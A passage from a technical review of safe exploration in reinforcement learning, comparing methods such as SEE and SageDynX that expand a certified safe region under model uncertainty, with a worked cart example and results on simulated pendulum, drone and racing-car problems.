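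Wendl and colleagues accept that the set has to grow but object to the separate phase for two reasons. First, the agent must begin by learning a policy unrelated to its task, which wastes computation and exploration. Second, the theory can then guarantee only that the final policy will be good, so the agent may perform badly until then.

The information bonus is meant to send the robot to the incline anyway. If its uncertainty there is 0.2, practising scores higher than staying at the desk once the weight on information is above 5. With a lower weight, the robot stays at the desk until something else changes. A separate phase removes this risk, but the designer must decide how long it lasts.

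The SOOPER experiments do not show whether expanding first is better than exploring with the task in mind, because none of the baselines expands first. In Wachi and Sui's Mars test, stopping the expansion early raised SNO-MDP's total reward considerably, which favours exploring with the task in mind. A designer who wants one model for many later tasks, or who doesn't yet know the task, still has good reason to expand first.

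*Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) studies such a case, in which the only goal is to learn how a system behaves. The method certifies a whole control plan if the system is likely to stay safe while the plan runs and likely to end where a reset is possible. The agent repeatedly runs the most uncertain certified plan, and stops when the uncertainty of every certified plan is below a chosen level.

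Their safety condition requires the agent to be safe with probability at least 1 − ε at each moment. This is weaker than requiring safety throughout a run, and Roderick and colleagues warn against confusing the two.

### Why the region and the model limit each other

However an agent explores, it can collect data only in states it is allowed to visit, and it may visit a state only if its model is good enough there. In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) work out where this process ends. They study deterministic systems with hard limits on the state, and assume that the agent can start from any state but cannot stop halfway through a run.

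The uncertain model lists, for each state and action, every next state that is still possible. A feasible zone is a set of state-action pairs that meets two conditions: every state in it respects the limits, and every possible next state also has an action in the zone. A better model rules out more next states, which makes the second condition easier to meet, so a larger zone can be certified.

Yang and colleagues prove that once the agent has found the largest zone for its present model, the zone can grow only if the agent rules out some next state for a state-action pair outside it. All the new data come from inside the zone, so the agent needs a way to use them to learn about pairs outside. Yang and colleagues use a limit L on how fast the dynamics can change, and ASE uses analogies for the same purpose.

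A cart on a track shows how the known region keeps growing and where it stops. The cart must not pass cell 10, and it can always stay where it is. Each push moves it one cell, but at first the model allows any move from zero to three cells. A push from cell 7 is certainly safe because it ends at 10 at worst, but a push from 8 might end at 11. The agent tries the push from 7 and lands on 8. Suppose it knows that starting one cell further along changes the result of a push by at most L cells.

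- With L = 1, a push from 8 can end no further than 9, so the agent tries it and lands on 9. A push from 9 can then end no further than 10, and the agent tries that too. A push from 10 might end at 11, so growth stops there, which is exactly right.
- With L = 2, the agent can certify the push from 8 but not the one from 9, and growth stops one cell too early.
- With L = 3, the first trial rules out nothing and growth never starts.

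Yang and colleagues' algorithm, safe equilibrium exploration (SEE), alternates between the two steps. It computes the largest zone for the current model, records the true outcome of every pair in the zone, and removes every outcome elsewhere that would break the limit L. It stops when neither the zone nor the model changes, a point they call the equilibrium. No safe experiment can then reduce any uncertainty that remains outside the zone.

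Removing every impossible outcome is NP-hard, so the practical version checks outcomes against one other pair at a time. Its running time still grows as N³M³, where N is the number of pairs and M is the maximum number of possible outcomes for each. One test problem, a pendulum on a coarse grid, has 3,087 pairs, so N³ alone is about 29 billion.

The algorithm violated no constraints on three small simulated problems. The table compares its final zone with the largest zone that an agent with a perfect model could certify.

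| Problem | Rounds | Share of the largest zone |
|---|---|---|
| Double integrator (a point steered by its acceleration) | 8 | 100% |
| Pendulum | 14 | 52% |
| Unicycle avoiding an obstacle | 10 | 96% |

Yang and colleagues give two possible reasons for the pendulum result. The equilibrium itself may be smaller than the largest zone, or the approximate removal step may have stopped growth too soon.

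How much the agent explores depends heavily on L. For the double integrator, where the true value is 1.73, the agent found the whole zone with L set to 1.9 but only about 1 per cent of it with L set to 2.0. Yang and colleagues suggest starting with a high estimate and lowering it until exploration makes progress, but never below the true value. An agent that doesn't know the true value cannot tell when its estimate has dropped below it. Estimating L from data helps only if the dynamics are no steeper outside the sampled region than inside it.

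### A guarantee without resets

SOOPER needs a reset after every episode, and SEE must be able to start from any state. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) prove a guarantee for an agent that has neither option. The agent has continuous states and unknown dynamics, and it must respect hard limits on states and actions throughout a single uninterrupted run.

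The agent begins in a safe set where a known policy can keep it indefinitely. Each plan must respect the limits and end in the safe set under every plausible model. Under at least one plausible model, the plan must also pass through a state where the uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The agent either reaches that state and learns something there, or ends up far from the planned path and learns that the model was wrong somewhere along the way. Every plan therefore produces useful data, even though the agent cannot steer precisely to the state it wants to measure.

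Prajapat and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent never breaks the limits and runs out of informative plans after a finite number of rounds. By then it has effectively certified every truly safe plan that keeps a margin ε from the limits and can be reached by gradually changing an already certified plan. They call this maximum safe dynamics exploration. The guarantee leaves out safe plans that can't be reached this way, just as SafeMDP's leaves out a safe area behind an unsafe belt.

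The margin ε cannot be arbitrarily small if there is noise, because small deviations can grow along a plan. The threshold for an informative state is

ε_c + L_w · (1 + q + q² + … + q^(H−1)) · (ε_c + noise bound),

where ε_c is the accuracy the agent aims for, H is the length of the plan, L_w limits how fast the uncertainty changes between neighbouring states, and q is L_w plus the corresponding limit for the dynamics. With q = 1.2, L_w = 0.2 and 30 steps, the factor in front of the last bracket is about 236. Noise of at most 0.01 then makes the threshold at least 2.4, whatever accuracy the agent aims for. If q is below 1, so that deviations die out, long plans are much less of a problem.

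Their second algorithm, SageDynX, explores only as far as the task requires. It computes an optimistic upper limit on the reward that any plan could earn and a pessimistic lower limit on what its best certified plan will earn. When the two are close enough, it stops exploring. Until then, it keeps a safe way back to the safe set. Unlike E4's agent, it replans from its current state without returning to that set.

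SageDynX's guarantee covers reward only over a fixed number of steps. It also assumes that the agent can get from any state in the safe set to any other within a limited time and already has an accurate model there. For very smooth dynamics, Prajapat and colleagues show that SageDynX needs a number of samples close to the minimum for any algorithm, apart from logarithmic factors.

SageDynX was tested on a simulated drone that had to trace a heart shape and on a simulated racing car. One comparison agent explored first, for 500 steps with the drone and 1,000 with the car, and only then pursued its task. SageDynX's total tracking error, measured against an agent that knew the dynamics, was at most about a tenth of the explore-first agent's. SageDynX also did far better than an agent that never updated its model. Computing one control sequence for the car took about 32 milliseconds, fast enough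 to do while the car is driving.

This is the most direct evidence against a separate expansion phase, but the score counts errors made during exploration, which an agent that explores first is bound to make. The result shows that an agent without a separate expansion phase accumulates less error while learning, not that the two-stage agent ends with a worse policy.
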